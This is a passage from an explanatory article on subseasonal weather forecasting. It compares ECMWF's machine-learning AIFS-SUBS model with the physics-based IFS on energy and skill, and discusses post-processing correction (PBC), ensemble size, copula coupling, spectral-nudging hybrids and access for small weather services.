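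The historical weather record might eventually depend less on physics-based models too. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that ECMWF scientists are testing whether models trained on observations can reconstruct past weather without traditional reanalysis.

### Energy and speed

According to Schloer and colleagues, a 46-day forecast with one AIFS-SUBS member runs about 920 times faster than one with the IFS and uses about 200 times less energy. Energy is the better comparison, because the IFS runs on conventional processors and AIFS-SUBS runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

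The IFS also describes the atmosphere in much more detail than AIFS-SUBS. It has a grid of about 36 km and 137 vertical levels, while AIFS-SUBS has a grid of about 100 km and 18 levels. This gives the IFS about ten times as many grid columns and nearly eight times as many levels, or about 80 times as many grid cells. Per cell, the IFS uses only about 2.5 times as much energy as AIFS-SUBS.

A coarser IFS would also need less computing, so machine learning alone does not account for the factor of 200. But AIFS-SUBS has similar skill to the full IFS at this range, which matters more than the number of grid cells to a user who needs weekly averages over large areas.

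Training also takes computing time up front. The main stage took about four days on 16 GPUs, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning adds to this, and ECMWF would have to repeat at least part of the work for each new version.

After that, running the model takes little energy. If ECMWF ran 101 AIFS-SUBS members every day and 200 hindcasts every second day, the total would use about as much energy as one member of the IFS ensemble. The IFS's own daily forecasts and hindcasts amount to more than 200 members.

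PBC adds almost nothing to either total. For pressure at one lead time, the 116,000 small regressions in Persistence++ need only about 30 billion multiplications, even with 10,000 training dates. A laptop can do that in about a minute once it has loaded the data. Almost all the computing for a PBC forecast therefore goes into running the underlying model. ECMWF already runs the IFS, so the correction adds very little to its computing.

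### What 1,000 members could add

Schloer and colleagues suggest using the energy savings to run ensembles of about 1,000 members. Such an ensemble would use as much energy as five IFS members and would reduce the part of the forecast due to chance.

If an ensemble of M independent members has no signal, the share of members below a threshold varies around its true value F with a variance of F(1 − F) ÷ M. Adding this up over the four thresholds between quintiles gives

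(0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16) ÷ M = 0.80 ÷ M

Climatology has an RPS of 0.80, so chance lowers the skill score by about 1 ÷ M.

| | 101 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost to chance | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Typical error in a probability of 20% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Typical error in a probability of 5% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Chance that no member predicts a 1% event | 36% | Less than 0.01% |

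A gain of 0.009 is worth having when the average skill of AIFS-SUBS is about 0.03, but it would be smaller after a correction that already reduces noise. If a regression gives the forecast a weight of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the loss from chance falls to a quarter of its size, and enlarging the ensemble from 101 to 1,000 members would add only about 0.002.

A larger ensemble could improve forecasts of rare events more. With 101 members, an event with a 1% chance appears in one member on average, and often in none. With 1,000, it appears in about ten, enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The extra members also help with combinations, such as a week that is both very cold and nearly windless, which an electricity supplier may fear more than either condition alone.

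Adding ensemble members can't correct errors that all of them share. If a model gives a 10% chance to an event whose true chance is 5%, a larger ensemble only estimates that 10% more precisely.

Using some of the saving for larger hindcasts may therefore be more useful. Increasing the number of members from 10 to 100 would cut the sampling error in PBC's training data by about two-thirds. A set of 100-member hindcasts covering 20 years would use as much energy as 10 IFS runs, compared with the 220 runs in ECMWF's current 11-member set. Nobody has yet shown how much the larger hindcasts would improve the corrected forecast.

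### Probabilities or whole weather sequences

PBC produces a separate set of probabilities for each place, week and variable, whereas each member of an ensemble is a complete weather sequence, with rain, temperature and wind for every place and day.

The difference matters to someone who manages a reservoir. Suppose that it will overflow only if both the upper and the lower half of its river basin are very wet in both week 3 and week 4. PBC gives a 30% chance of a very wet week for each half in each week. The risk of overflow still depends on how these four events go together:

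| Relationship between the four events | Chance that all four happen |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.8% |
| The two halves always match, but the weeks are independent | 9% |
| All four always happen together | 30% |

PBC's probabilities are identical in all three cases. With an ensemble, the manager can count the members in which all four events happen. If 15 out of 101 do, the estimated risk is about 15%. The manager can also run each member's daily rain through a river model, which accounts for a wet week 3 saturating the soil and sending more of week 4's rain into the river.

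But the ensemble's rain forecasts have the errors PBC was designed to remove. One solution is to train PBC on the quantity the manager needs. Guan and colleagues note that PBC works for any weather variable, spatial grid and number of bins. The manager could add up the rain over the basin and both weeks for every forecast and hindcast member, then train PBC to predict whether the total will exceed a dangerous level. This would correct only the probability of exceeding that level, so a drought planner in the same basin would have to train another version.

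Another solution is ensemble copula coupling, a standard technique that combines PBC's probabilities with the ensemble's sequences. For each place and week, the forecaster draws as many rainfall amounts from the corrected distribution as there are members. The driest member gets the smallest amount, the next driest gets the next smallest, and so on. A member that was wet across the whole basin for two weeks stays wet, but the amounts now follow PBC's probabilities. The forecaster must assume how amounts are distributed within each bin, especially the wettest, which has no upper limit. Using the 20 bins from the test of extremes would reduce this problem.

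This technique also assumes that the ensemble correctly represents which places and weeks tend to be wet together. Beucler and colleagues warn that developers often apply CRPS-based training scores, the type used for AIFS-SUBS, to each variable and place separately. A network can then give accurate probabilities for every cell but misrepresent how conditions in different cells vary together. The competition scores would not reveal this error, because they also evaluate each cell separately.

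Spatial detail also matters for a single basin. A basin of 100,000 square kilometres covers about four cells of the 1.5-degree grid that Guan and colleagues used for PBC, eight cells of the AIFS-SUBS grid and more than 80 of the IFS grid. If mountains make one side of the basin much wetter than the other, the IFS is more likely to represent the difference.

### Steering a physics-based ensemble with a learned one

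Forecasters can also combine the two kinds of model while the forecast is running. In spectral nudging, an extra term in the physics-based model keeps pulling its large-scale weather patterns towards a learned forecast. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single IFS forecasts. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a 50-member ensemble.

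The method changes only patterns wider than about 2,000 km, and leaves smaller features such as individual storms to the IFS. It adjusts the rotation of the winds and a measure of temperature that allows for humidity:

rate of change = usual IFS physics − (IFS value − learned value) ÷ 12 hours

If an IFS member is 2 °C warmer than the learned forecast over a wide region, the extra term alone would reduce the difference to about 0.7 °C after 12 hours and 0.3 °C after 24. The physics also continues to act, so the two forecasts never match exactly.

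Each IFS member follows its own learned member, which started from the same conditions. If they all followed a single learned forecast, their large-scale patterns would become too alike and the ensemble would understate the forecast's uncertainty.

In 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, the hybrid extended useful skill by up to two days in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. Its tropical cyclone tracks improved by 12–24 hours between days 3 and 6, and wind strength stayed as realistic as in the ordinary IFS. At weather stations, the gains were only about 1–3%. The learned ensemble matched the hybrid approximately on large-scale patterns and beat it on near-ground temperature, but its cyclones were much too weak. The hybrid's main advantage over the learned ensemble is therefore local detail, such as strong winds.

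Nudging saves no energy, because the full physics-based ensemble still has to run. It adds about 9% to the ensemble's computation, and the learned forecast adds a small amount more.

The forecasts ran for only 15 days, so they ended before week 3. In the winter months, the hybrid forecast temperatures in the middle of the tropical atmosphere less accurately than the IFS beyond day 12. Nudging can help only while the learned model is better than the IFS at large scales, and AIFS-SUBS has little such advantage in the Northern Hemisphere from week 3.

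Hindcasts are a further obstacle because the learned model, like AIFS-SUBS, was trained on many of the years they cover. Polichtchouk and colleagues got encouraging results using ordinary IFS hindcasts to calculate an index of extreme weather. This might be harder with PBC, because it would learn from errors in the ordinary IFS that nudging had already reduced.

### Who can use PBC?

Judah Cohen told Gizmodo that Kenya's meteorological office is experimenting with PBC to improve its monsoon forecasts, but he gave no results from this early trial. MicroDuet's weekly competition entries show that PBC can run in real time, but a national service also has to issue forecasts reliably and explain them to the public.

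The code is free, and PBC doesn't need a supercomputer. Guan and colleagues hope this will help weather services with few resources. They note that much of the evidence for the value of subseasonal forecasts comes from isolated case studies, each with its own custom correction. A shared tool would save a small service from developing its own correction.

Access to forecasts may be a bigger obstacle than computing. A service that relied on ECMWF's forecasts could face the same late deliveries and data problems that MicroDuet's team faced in the AI Weather Quest.

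Running AIFS-SUBS locally would avoid some of these problems, since ECMWF has released the trained model. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that a related network on a grid of the same size ran 60 steps in less than a minute per member on one GPU. AIFS-SUBS needs 46 steps for a 46-day forecast, so 100 members should take less than two hours. The service could then correct the forecasts with PBC, though it would still need ECMWF's analysis every day and a set of hindcasts.

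A service could make the correction more useful by training PBC on its own rain gauge records instead of ERA5. It could also choose a target that matters more to farmers than weekly rainfall totals. Many farmers want to know when the rains will start and whether a long dry spell will follow, because planting too early can kill the seedlings. Weekly rainfall probabilities don't show this directly. The service would have to identify the start of the rains in each ensemble member's daily rainfall, then train PBC on those dates.
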